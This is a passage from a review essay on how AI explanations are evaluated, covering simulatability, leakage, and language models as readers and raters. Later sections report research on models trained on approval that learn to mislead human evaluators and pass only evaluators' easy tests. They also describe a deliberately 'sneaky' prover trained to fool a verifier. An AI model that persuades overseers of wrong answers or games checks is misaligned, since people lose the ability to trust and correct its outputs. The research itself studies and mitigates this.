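1. The reader predicts the model's decision from the input alone.
2. The reader predicts it from the input and the explanation.
3. The reader predicts it from the explanation alone. If this prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking.
4. The researcher calculates the accuracy gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations.
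5. The score is the plain average of the two gains, however many explanations are in each group.

Here is an invented example with two methods and 100 explanations from each:

| | Method E | Method F |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking explanations | 80 | 40 |
| Right without the explanation, then with it | 56, then 76 (+25 points) | 28, then 38 (+25 points) |
| Non-leaking explanations | 20 | 60 |
| Right without the explanation, then with it | 12, then 11 (-5 points) | 36, then 42 (+10 points) |
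| Accuracy with explanations | 87% | 80% |
| Accuracy gain | 19 points | 16 points |
| Leakage-adjusted score | 10 | 17.5 |

Method E has higher accuracy and a larger gain, but only because its explanations reveal the decision more often. When they don't reveal it, they mislead readers slightly.

Hase and colleagues found a similar reversal with a small language model as the reader. On common-sense questions, the reader named the decision 92.3% of the time with explanations from a model that chose its answer first and then justified it, and 90.1% of the time with explanations written by people. But the adjusted scores were -1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for people's. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader was right more than 98% of the time with either kind of explanation, so accuracy could hardly differ between them.

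The adjustment has its own problems. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of people's explanations leak on the sentence task, so half of the adjusted score depends on the remaining 3%. The scores also changed a lot when they retrained the models, with three training runs of one method giving -15.8, -5.6 and -4.7. With three possible answers, an explanation that reveals nothing will count as leaking about a third of the time, because the reader guesses right by luck.

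Leaking isn't necessarily bad, either, as Hase and colleagues stress. An explanation that gives a bank's rule and the applicant's debts lets a reader work out the decision without seeing the application, which is what a good explanation should do. The adjustment compares explanations that leak equally, so it doesn't penalise them for leaking.

Hase and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate explanations from 1 to 5, and this is the best evidence that leakage affects ratings. They told the workers to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. In their regressions, leaking explanations still got higher ratings, by 0.21 points on the common-sense questions and 0.27 on the sentence task. Explanations from which the reader predicted correctly, given the input as well, got ratings only 0.14 and 0.20 points higher, and the 0.14 was not significant. (The exact sizes are uncertain,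 because the average ratings in two of the paper's tables don't match.)

Explanations that improved predictions weren't rated higher. Among leaking explanations of the common-sense questions, those that turned a wrong prediction into a right one had an average rating of 2.58, compared with 2.65 for those that made no difference. Among non-leaking explanations, the averages were 2.28 and 2.40. A language model made the predictions, so different explanations might have helped people. But these ratings are what we would expect if raters mostly noticed whether an explanation pointed to the answer.

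Removing the answer from an explanation doesn't fully solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues masked decisions stated outright in the explanations, accuracy fell by only 1.8 to 3.6 points. Paraphrases can also leak the answer. *RORA* (2024) proposes finding the words that may leak it, creating altered examples in which those words are no longer a useful clue, and training a model to evaluate explanations without relying on them.

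*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* had language models predict a classifier's decisions from examples and explanations, with class names such as "surgeon" replaced by labels such as "Class_0". The paper also tested a fake explanation method that only named the class, which let the models learn that Class_0 meant surgeon. This method gave no information about how the classifier worked, but it scored higher than every real method.

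### Readers who solve the problem themselves

Readers who give the correct answer can score higher at predicting a model's decisions than readers who understand the model. If a model is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, someone who ignores its explanations and always answers correctly will match 90% of its decisions. Another reader follows the explanations and predicts 85% of the decisions, equally accurate when the model is right and when it is wrong. She scores lower even though she understands the model far better.

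A test balanced by correctness, like Hase and Bansal's, reverses the order:

| Reader | When the model is right | When the model is wrong | Random items | Balanced items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct answer, ignores the explanation | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Follows the explanation | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

But balancing requires a lot of data. If a model is right 90% of the time, a researcher who needs 100 errors has to collect about 1,000 decisions.

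Even then, readers may make the same mistakes as the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models that saw only the task and the class names still matched more than 70% of a classifier's decisions on several balanced datasets. Always giving the correct answer would match only 50%, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Perhaps reviews that one model misclassifies are also hard for others to classify. So even on a balanced test, researchers need to measure how accurately readers predict the model's decisions without explanations.

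Balancing also doesn't stop the model's correct answers from creating a correlation between ratings and accuracy. Raters may give higher ratings when the model is right, since the explanation is more likely to make sense. Readers who answer the question correctly on their own will match the model whenever it is right. Ratings and accuracy will then rise together even if nobody learns anything from the explanations.

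This effect seems small but not negligible in Hase and Bansal's ratings. On average, ratings were 0.32 points higher for correct decisions about reviews and 0.45 points higher for correct decisions about incomes, though neither difference was significant. With a standard deviation of about 1.67 within each group, the income difference would produce a correlation of about 0.13 between ratings and accuracy if every reader just gave the correct answer on a balanced test. A true correlation of 0.6 would also be measured as about 0.13 with single ratings and single guesses. A result of 0.13 could therefore mean that ratings predict accuracy well or that they don't predict it at all.

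One way to avoid the problem is to choose a task that people do poorly. Arora and colleagues chose fake hotel reviews partly because people are only about 60% accurate at spotting them, while their classifiers were right almost 90% of the time. This meant participants couldn't match the classifier by relying on their own judgement. But even with explanations, they couldn't predict its decisions much better than chance, so their accuracy varied too little.

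### A study that could tell these apart

A better study would ask readers to predict the model's answers on new inputs related to the explained one. For each explanation, researchers could choose two inputs that the model gets right and two that it gets wrong. A reader who always predicts the correct answer would then score 50% on every explanation, so this strategy couldn't create a correlation between scores and ratings. Balancing the inputs for each explanation is stricter than balancing the test as a whole. Half of the explained decisions should also be wrong, to show whether raters mark down accurate accounts of bad reasoning.

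The raters and readers should be different people. Otherwise, someone might rate an explanation lower after guessing wrong, or follow it because they had rated it highly. Three raters would judge each explanation without seeing the new inputs.

For each explanation, readers would be randomly assigned to one of three groups. All three would see the original input and the model's decision. One group would also see the real explanation, another would see a placebo of the same length, and the third would see nothing more. Because the placebo group would also know the decision, any difference between it and the real-explanation group couldn't be due to the explanation revealing that decision. Raters would judge both the real explanations and the placebos without knowing which were which.

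To choose a sample size, researchers have to state the effect they want to detect. Suppose it is a true correlation of 0.3 between the rating of an explanation and its accuracy gain over no explanation. Each of the four new inputs gets three guesses per group, or 12 guesses with the explanation and 12 without it. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 15 points and a single guess is as noisy as before, the reliability of the measured gain is about 0.40. The average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.73, so the expected correlation is

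$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.73 \times 0.40} \approx 0.16$$

For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, the number of explanations is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.16)}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 300$$

With three groups, 300 explanations require 10,800 guesses, or 360 readers making 30 guesses each. Rating the real explanations and the placebos takes another 1,800 judgements, or 60 raters at the same rate. That is a little over twice as many people as Arora and colleagues recruited. Researchers should run a pilot first, because the sample size depends on reliabilities they can only guess beforehand. Their analysis should also allow for differences between people, since each person contributes 30 judgements.

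| What is true | What the study should find |
|---|---|
| Noise hid a real relation | A correlation of about 0.16 among real explanations |
| Leakage or correct answers created the earlier agreement | A correlation near zero among real explanations |
| Raters respond to form alone | Placebos rated as highly as real explanations, although only the real ones help readers |
| Raters can recognise only poor explanations | Lower ratings and smaller gains for placebos, but little correlation among real explanations |

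More than one of these could be true. A null result also wouldn't rule out a weak correlation. If the observed correlation were exactly zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from about -0.11 to 0.11. After correction for noise, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.2, slightly below the average that Prinz and colleagues found when people judged their own reading.

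## Whether models can stand in for human readers and raters

A study with 360 human readers is expensive, so many researchers now give explanations to language models instead. A model can read thousands of explanations overnight and either guess what another model decided or score each explanation for clarity. How well the results apply to people depends on how closely the model's guesses and scores match theirs.

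A model reader doesn't have to be as accurate as people to be useful. Suppose people reproduce decisions 70% of the time with explanation A and 65% with explanation B, while a model does so 85% and 80% of the time. The model is far better at the task, but it still ranks the two explanations correctly, because it is 15 points too high for both. Let $h$ be people's accuracy, $m$ the model's, and $e = m - h$ the model's error as a substitute. Then

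$$m_A - m_B = (h_A - h_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

The ranking is certain to be right only if $e_A$ and $e_B$ differ by less than people's accuracies do. If the model were 15 points too high for A but 21 too high for B, it would pick B. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which compares 14 models with the results of five user studies, derives conditions of this kind. These conditions imply that a substitute is least reliable when two explanations are similar in quality, which is when researchers most need a sensitive test.

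There is some evidence that model readers respond similarly to people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's guesses agreed with those of human readers about as well as the readers agreed with one another. But even 90% agreement wouldn't be enough to rank two explanations that differ by 5 points, because the disagreements could all favour the same one. *ConSim* (2025), which uses model readers, cites a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues as evidence that conclusions from models tend to correlate with those from people, but treats its own results as an approximation that could justify a later study with people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* points out that De Bona and colleagues tested only one user study, and checked whether models reproduced its effects, not whether they ranked several explanations correctly.

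Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, are more sceptical. They found that models' answers diverged from people's when a small change in wording greatly changed the meaning, even for a model trained on data from psychological experiments. Explanations often depend on small differences in wording, such as whether a bank's rule covers applicants "with" or "without" a guarantor. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against people for every new use.

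### Models that read explanations

Mayne and colleagues used model readers on a scale that would be hard to match with people. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the accuracy gain divided by the largest possible gain. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six contain records about people, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who might quit, incomes and a bank's marketing calls. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about a car. The cases in a pair differ in only a few details, so a reader might learn how a model diagnosed one patient and then have to predict its diagnosis for a slightly older one.

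Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, made the predictions. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models being explained, but the average gain ranged from 6.0% of the possible improvement on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

For each of the ten explained models that Mayne and colleagues list separately, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations left all five model readers wrong. If each reader were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be wrong about once in 3,000 cases. So the readers tend to fail on the same cases. Perhaps those explanations would mislead anyone, or perhaps models share tendencies that people don't have. Adding human readers might help distinguish these possibilities in a way that adding a sixth model wouldn't.

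Model readers can detect effects that are too small for most human studies, such as the slight advantage of models' explanations of their own decisions over explanations written by models from other families. To make this a fair test of self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues excluded readers from the same family as the model being explained or the model that wrote the explanation. The advantage appeared even for the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason at length before answering, so access to a private chain of reasoning can't fully account for it.

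In ordinary accuracy, the advantage is tiny. The largest plain gain for any explained model was 10.8 points and the largest normalized gain 36.5%. If these belong to the same model, readers were right about 70% of the time without its explanations. The typical advantage, about 3 percentage points of normalized gain, is then worth

$$0.03 \times (1 - 0.70) = 0.009$$

or about one extra correct prediction in 110. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with human readers at around 80% accuracy, researchers would need roughly 31,000 independent guesses for each kind of explanation. The finding is interesting for what it suggests about models, but no customer would notice the difference.

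Hong and Roth had both people and models predict GPT-4's answers, so the two can be roughly compared. The 28 human participants were all students, and 18 gave themselves the highest score for familiarity with language models, so they were probably better prepared than most customers would be. Even so, explanations gave them only about 5% of the possible gain. GPT-4.1, reading GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, got 44% when its refusals to guess were counted as errors, and 15% when only the questions it guessed on were counted. Testing only the model, and counting refusals as errors, would have overestimated how much explanations helped people by a factor of about eight.

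### Which explanations help a model reader

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared explanations written by the model being explained with explanations from a method that removes parts of the input to find which ones most affect the output. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, with and without an explanation, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

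| Explanation | Average change in exact matches (points) |
|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +21.5 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | +13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and words, in a template | +8.6 |
| Model's justification after answering | +3.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | +2.1 |
| Most influential word, in a template | -0.3 |

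The rewritten version is the most relevant to ratings. GPT-4o mini turned the selected evidence into one fluent sentence, which people would probably find more pleasant to read than "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". But it helped the reader much less than the quoted sentence. Hong and Roth conclude that information matters more than fluency. However, the rewriter had to be concise, so it may have dropped details that the template kept. The experiment therefore shows that a fluent version can be less useful, but not that fluency is the cause.

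The step-by-step reasoning helped most, but partly because it contained facts about the passage. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question is when that office was founded. The reader correctly predicts that the model will give no answer, but it does so from what it learned about the passage, not about how the model works. Reasoning written by Llama 3 raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the reader predicted Llama's own answers and by 18.2 points on average when the reader predicted the other two models' answers, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

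Hong and Roth also tried a second machine reader, a smaller student model trained on the explained model's answers, with or without its explanations. The two readers' gains agreed fairly well for step-by-step reasoning, but for the template explanations the correlation was weak or negative. An explanation that helped GPT-5 mini immediately therefore didn't necessarily help train the student. If the two readers' results differ for the same explanations, at least one reader must be a poor stand-in for people. Hong and Roth leave open how closely their results match human understanding.

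### Chess explanations from the wrong puzzle

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested whether a reader can work out a chess move from its explanation. GPT-4.1 mini chose and explained moves in endgame puzzles. Parfenova then removed the names of moves and other direct clues from the explanations and asked other models which move GPT-4.1 mini had chosen.

| What the reader saw | Llama 3.3 named the move | Qwen3 named the move |
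|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation without direct clues | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |
| Position and explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Almost all of the benefit came from leakage. But with the clues removed, both models failed to produce a usable move more than half the time, whereas any club player could at least name a move. Parfenova counted these failures as errors.

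On a larger set of puzzles, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 38% to 40% of the moves when it read its own explanations without the clues. It might understand its own hints best, or it might have picked the same moves again from the position alone. Parfenova's position-only tests can't rule out the second possibility because they cover only the other two readers. The same problem arises whenever one model is both writer and reader.

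In a further experiment, another model, Qwen2.5, scored every legal move in 50 puzzles. When it saw only the position, the correct move was among its top three in 42% of puzzles. With a short explanation taken from a different puzzle, this fell to 26%. With longer explanations full of calculations, it fell from 40% to 22%. The explanations were plausible chess writing, but about a different position. A human player who read about a passed pawn that wasn't there would presumably notice and stop reading. A language model calculates its output from all the text it gets, so an irrelevant paragraph can change its answer.

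The irrelevant explanations made Qwen2.5 rank the correct move lower, but they didn't make it clearly worse at reproducing GPT-4.1 mini's decision. Qwen2.5 ranked the move GPT-4.1 mini had chosen in its top three in 22% of puzzles without an explanation and 20% with an irrelevant short one. In the comparison for longer explanations, the figure was 16% both without an explanation and with an irrelevant one.

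### Models that rate explanations

In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 3,500 explanations of answers to common-sense questions. Five people rated each explanation on eight aspects, and four language models did the same. Replacing a random person's ratings with a model's usually left agreement within the group about the same, so by that measure the better models were comparable to a typical human rater.

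Their agreement with the majority of the five people varied more. GPT-4o had an average correlation of 0.72 with the majority. The best result from any model ranged from 0.93, on whether an explanation contrasts the possible answers, down to 0.54, on whether it contains unnecessary information. Models also did well, at 0.84, on identifying which answer an explanation supports. This is the closest of the eight to a reader's task, and its answer can be checked, whereas whether a sentence is unnecessary depends on what the reader already knows.

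Brassard and colleagues also asked whether a model could replace a missing rater. The majority vote of two people correlated at about 0.81 with the majority vote of all five. Adding a model raised the correlation to 0.83, while adding a third person instead raised it to 0.89. This comparison somewhat favours the third person, whose vote is also counted in the five-person majority. Brassard and colleagues recommend using models during development and people for the final evaluation.

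It would be tempting to reason that if model ratings match people's, and people's ratings predict accuracy, then model ratings predict accuracy too. But correlations don't combine like this. If model ratings have a correlation of $a$ with human ratings, and human ratings have a correlation of $b$ with accuracy, the correlation between model ratings and accuracy can be anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

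With $a = 0.72$ and $b = 0.3$, the correlation between model ratings and people's accuracy can be anywhere from -0.45 to 0.88, so researchers have to measure it directly. Model ratings might predict accuracy much better than human ratings do, or they might be higher when accuracy is lower.

### What changes a model's ratings

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of tabular predictions more than 17,000 times. The role described in the prompt (developer, data scientist, manager or end user) accounted for about 71% of the variation in perceived simplicity, and scores were lowest when the model played an end user. Adding a plot to the text raised the ratings on every dimension.

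The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness scores. SHAP, which scores how far each detail of a case pushed the prediction up or down, came first, and LIME came last. However, the prompt names the method, and SHAP has a good reputation in the papers that language models learn from, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating that reputation. The prompt also names the type of model that made the prediction, and explanations of logistic regression, which textbooks describe as easy to interpret, got the highest transparency scores. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues could test whether the names affected the scores by swapping the labels.

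Technical checks don't settle whether models can stand in for human raters. For SHAP and LIME explanations, the results of a deletion test like the one Colin and colleagues used barely correlated with GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings (-0.13). The ratings correlated more strongly, at up to 0.75, with how stable an explanation remained under small changes to the input. But Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may only reflect that SHAP is both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

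The model was also compared with 48 people. Across 32 combinations of four explanations and eight dimensions, the correlation between average human and model ratings was 0.69. This figure combines agreement about which dimensions score higher with agreement about which explanations are better. If people and the model both rate explanations as generally clearer than they are actionable, the correlation can be high even if they disagree completely about which explanation is clearest.

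Correlations for individual dimensions varied widely, from 1.00 for perceived simplicity to 0.39 for clarity and -0.89 for actionability. Each figure comes from only four explanations, and two unrelated rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24, so none means much alone. But they give little support for using the model to choose the most actionable explanation. The comparison also averaged over all four roles, so it didn't test them against real managers or developers.

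### A model as writer and reader

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether highly rated explanations are useful, using language models as readers and no human participants. They trained a model to forecast a household's weekly electricity use and calculated SHAP scores for 60 forecasts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the scores into prose, then acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgements in five experiments. In an earlier study, language models had given the two models' explanations average quality scores of 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5.

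The readers always saw the forecast and the data behind it. In the comparisons below, they also saw the SHAP scores, so only the prose differed.

| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, repeated for the placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when the data change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
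| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the placebo test, some readers got an explanation written for a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, about as often as readers who got the real explanation or none. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with a real one and 3.90 with a placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content. The increase was significant for real explanations but not quite for placebos (p = 0.051). Both increases were much smaller than the one among Hong and Roth's human readers, whose confidence rose by more than a point on a scale of the same length.

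The placebo test provides little evidence about whether readers can reproduce decisions, because they already knew the forecast and had to guess how wrong it was. It isn't clear that anyone could do this from the information they had, and even a perfect explanation of how the forecaster works might not show when it will be wrong. The error was medium-sized in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always answered "medium" would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the models were under any condition.

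The results were also unstable. The first two rows of the table nominally compare the same conditions, but accuracy with prose was 39.2% in one experiment and 47.9% in the other. That gap is larger than any effect of the prose on this task. The placebo test also left wide uncertainty about real explanations, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 2.28 times the odds of a correct answer without them. If accuracy without explanations were 45%, that interval would put accuracy with them between about 36% and 65%.

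Only the third task resembles counterfactual simulation. On that task, the prose raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but the difference was not significant. Lukassen and colleagues correctly report no clear benefit, but 60 forecasts are too few to rule out a useful one.

The one clear effect on accuracy was harmful. When the researchers corrupted the data to make winter consumption look low and summer consumption look high, the forecaster produced bad forecasts and the writers explained them as if nothing were wrong. Readers who saw these explanations caught half as many of the bad forecasts. They also accepted slightly more of the good ones, so the explanations mainly made them more likely to call a forecast reliable. Averaged over the two kinds of forecast, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 56.7%.

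Because all the explanations came from a highly rated source, the study can't show whether better-rated explanations help more than worse-rated ones. It does show that high ratings from models don't guarantee that an explanation will help a model. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the gap would be larger for people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing. But there is also good reason to expect a smaller gap, since GPT-4o can read a table of SHAP scores and gains little from prose that repeats it. The prose is meant for people who can't read the table, and it may be the only information they can use.

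### Reasoning that trains models but tires people

The opposite can also happen, where a model benefits from text that people can hardly bear to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small student models to answer questions such as which other employer a man had while he worked at a certain university. The training examples included one of four kinds of text before the correct answer:

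- the long reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 produced when it answered correctly
- a summary of that reasoning
- an explanation written afterwards from it
- a short trace, built by fixed rules, that names the type of question and quotes the relevant fact

Separately, 100 people rated these texts on a five-point scale, 25 for each kind. The rule-based traces scored 4.86 for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, and R1's reasoning scored 3.31. On mental demand, where lower is better, the traces scored 2.31 and R1's reasoning scored 4.65. The summaries and explanations scored between the two on both measures.

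The students' results were nearly the reverse of the human ratings. R1's reasoning produced the most accurate student for three of the four models tested, all but Qwen3-8B, while the rule-based traces generally did worst. If ratings and training value were unrelated, the best-rated of the four kinds of trace would do worst and the worst-rated would do best about one time in twelve, so the reversal could be luck. Still, there is little sign here that people's ratings predict what helps a student.

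Training on false traces sometimes worked better than training on correct ones. In another experiment, Bhambri and colleagues paired correct answers with traces that named the wrong type of question and quoted the wrong fact. One small student, Qwen3-1.7B, was then right 63.9% of the time, compared with 52.9% after training on correct traces and 60.3% after training on answers alone. On a dataset of real search queries, correct traces led to higher accuracy than false ones (26.3% compared with 20.3%). The students may have learned the form of the traces but little of their meaning.

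These students had a different task from ordinary readers. They were trained on thousands of examples and then answered new questions without seeing an explanation, and Bhambri and colleagues scored them against the correct answer, not R1's. A text can be excellent training material without being a good explanation of a decision. Bhambri and colleagues recommend producing training material and explanations separately. In a shorter paper on the same experiments, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), they mention that OpenAI's gpt-oss models already do something similar by showing users a summary instead of the full reasoning.

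### Why help for a model may not help a person

Several of these differences come from the reader's attention span and background knowledge. A model can process ten pages of repetitive reasoning and may find the one useful line on page seven. A person would have stopped reading by then, so a long explanation could score well with model readers and badly with human ones. A model would also have an advantage with a short explanation full of technical terms, because it can interpret terms that a person may not know.

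Models may also have learned from much the same text as the model they are predicting. For example, a medical model might explain a diagnosis by writing that the patient's "overall risk profile" is concerning. A person would learn almost nothing from this, but another language model with similar training may associate the phrase with the same few risk factors and predict the next diagnosis correctly. Models trained to read explanations have a further advantage, because they can learn which parts to ignore, as Kunz and colleagues' classifier apparently did.

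Model readers are still useful for questions about people. They are well suited to finding explanations that leak the decision or contradict the explained model's behaviour on related cases, since those faults depend little on who is reading. If a thorough, knowledgeable model reader can't predict anything from an explanation, people may not be able to either, unless the model reader already had the same information in another form, as it did with the electricity forecasts. Success with a model reader is weaker evidence, because it may have depended on thoroughness or background knowledge that people lack.

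## Training explanations on approval or on readers' accuracy

Developers can also use ratings to train a model to write explanations. A weak relation between ratings and accuracy then matters more, because the model learns to produce whatever raises its ratings, including polished wording that gives readers no information about the decision.

### What the highest-rated explanation is best at

The simplest way to optimise for ratings is to generate many explanations and keep the one raters like best. Suppose a rating is the sum of two unrelated parts:

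$$R = A + F$$

Here $A$ is the part of the rating that reflects how accurately readers reproduce the decision, and $F$ is the part that reflects raters' taste for fluent writing. If ratings and accuracy have a correlation of 0.3, $A$ accounts for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in ratings and $F$ for the other 91%. If both parts are normally distributed, the same split applies on average to any rise in the rating, so an explanation rated one point above average gets 0.09 of that point from accuracy and 0.91 from fluency.

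Selecting explanations by their ratings does not by itself lower readers' accuracy. If readers are right 65% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between explanations, the top-rated of ten explanations has an expected accuracy of 72%, and the top-rated of 1,000 has 80%. Fluency rises about three times as fast as accuracy when both are measured in standard deviations.

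The harm from training on approval comes from rare explanations that raters like but that mislead readers. Suppose one explanation in 100 is so slick that raters rank it above every ordinary one, but readers who see it reproduce the decision correctly only 40% of the time.

| Explanations to choose from | Fluency of the winner, no slick ones (standard deviations above average) | Accuracy, no slick ones | Chance of at least one slick one | Accuracy, with slick ones |
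|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65% | 1% | 65% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 72% | 10% | 69% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 76% | 63% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 80% | almost 100% | 40% |

Choosing the highest-rated of ten explanations still improves readers' accuracy, but choosing the highest-rated of 100 leads to lower accuracy than picking at random. This would be hard to predict from a study of ordinary explanations. If raters rate slick explanations four standard deviations above average, the overall correlation between ratings and accuracy falls only from 0.30 to about 0.21.

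Training a model on approval resembles choosing from a very large pool of explanations, since a model that happens to write a slick explanation gets a high reward and writes more like it. Similarly, a model trained on readers' accuracy will learn to leak the decision in its explanations if that is the easiest way to make readers guess correctly.

### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's judgements, then train a language model to score well on it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

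For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots' replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program.

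| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, though that model's programs often failed the evaluator's first test.

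Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because this training had not rewarded the models for arguing well.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the main result to bugs that made the training unrealistic. The code cut the passages so short that the model usually couldn't have found the answer, and it didn't give the reward models the passages at all. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the experiments, the reward and the model's accuracy rose together, but they didn't repeat the human part of the study.

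So the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. But a reward model without access to the passage can judge an argument on little except how it sounds, so the original setup nearly tests training on persuasiveness alone. People did accept more wrong answers after that training. The fixed version suggests that the harm depends on how much information the reward model has, just as the harm in the selection argument depends on how much of the rating reflects accuracy.

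The evaluators also saw the model's answer and judged whether it was right, which is a different task from reproducing a decision. Training on approval may even have made the model's own choice easier to reproduce. Before training, one argument supported answer A at the start and answer B by the end, and an evaluator complained that it was unclear which was correct. After training, the arguments were more consistent, including those for wrong answers. That consistency would help a reader name the model's choice, but it would also remove a clue that evaluators could use to find mistakes.

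### Training on whether a checker can spot mistakes

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that others can check. They first rewarded it only for correct answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and largely unintelligible, and solved each problem several times. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

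Their alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

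The next verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again. The main human study collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people. As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they judged them about as well as they judged the original model's solutions. The prover gained about half as much accuracy as it would have from training on correctness alone.

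What helped a small model also helped people, which is encouraging for training explanations with a model in place of human readers. But the verifier's size mattered. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size (measured by pretraining computation), the prover produced repetitive nonsense, and when they were the same size, solutions were often correct but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work and that a very large one makes mistakes the prover can easily anticipate, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen settings caused these problems.

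They also ran a version in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. In each round, they continued training the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. This is an example of the selection argument, with a small model as the rater. Later verifiers, which had trained on the resulting mistakes, generally took longer to fool. However, in a small pilot study with design flaws, people were no better at judging solutions from later rounds.

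Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second model, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong. On a test set of maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with a version of the original game. The translator's answer matched the solver's in 99.8% of cases. An explanation must at least keep the answer if people are to reproduce the decision from it, but Kim and Lee had no human readers, so we don't know whether people find the translations easier to follow.

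Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a solution that people can check from an explanation of how the model reasoned. A clear, correct proof passes their test even if the model found the answer another way. Their human judges, like those in Wen and colleagues' study, had to decide whether a solution was correct, not predict the model's decision.

### Training on the reader's guess

Yang and colleagues get closer to training on reproduction accuracy itself. Their method works as follows:

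1. A language model, the explainer, sees the situation but not the decision, and writes an explanation.
2. After each sentence, a second language model, the proxy, estimates the probability of every possible decision.
3. The reward for a sentence is the change in the probability of the true decision.
4. The explainer gets an extra reward at the end if the most probable decision is the true one.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the explainer to earn more reward.

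If $p_k$ is the probability of the true decision after sentence $k$, the reward for that sentence is

$$r_k = p_k - p_{k-1}$$

In an invented example, a bank's model can approve a loan application, refuse it or refer it to a manager, and it has refused. Given only the application, the proxy assigns refusal a probability of 0.30.

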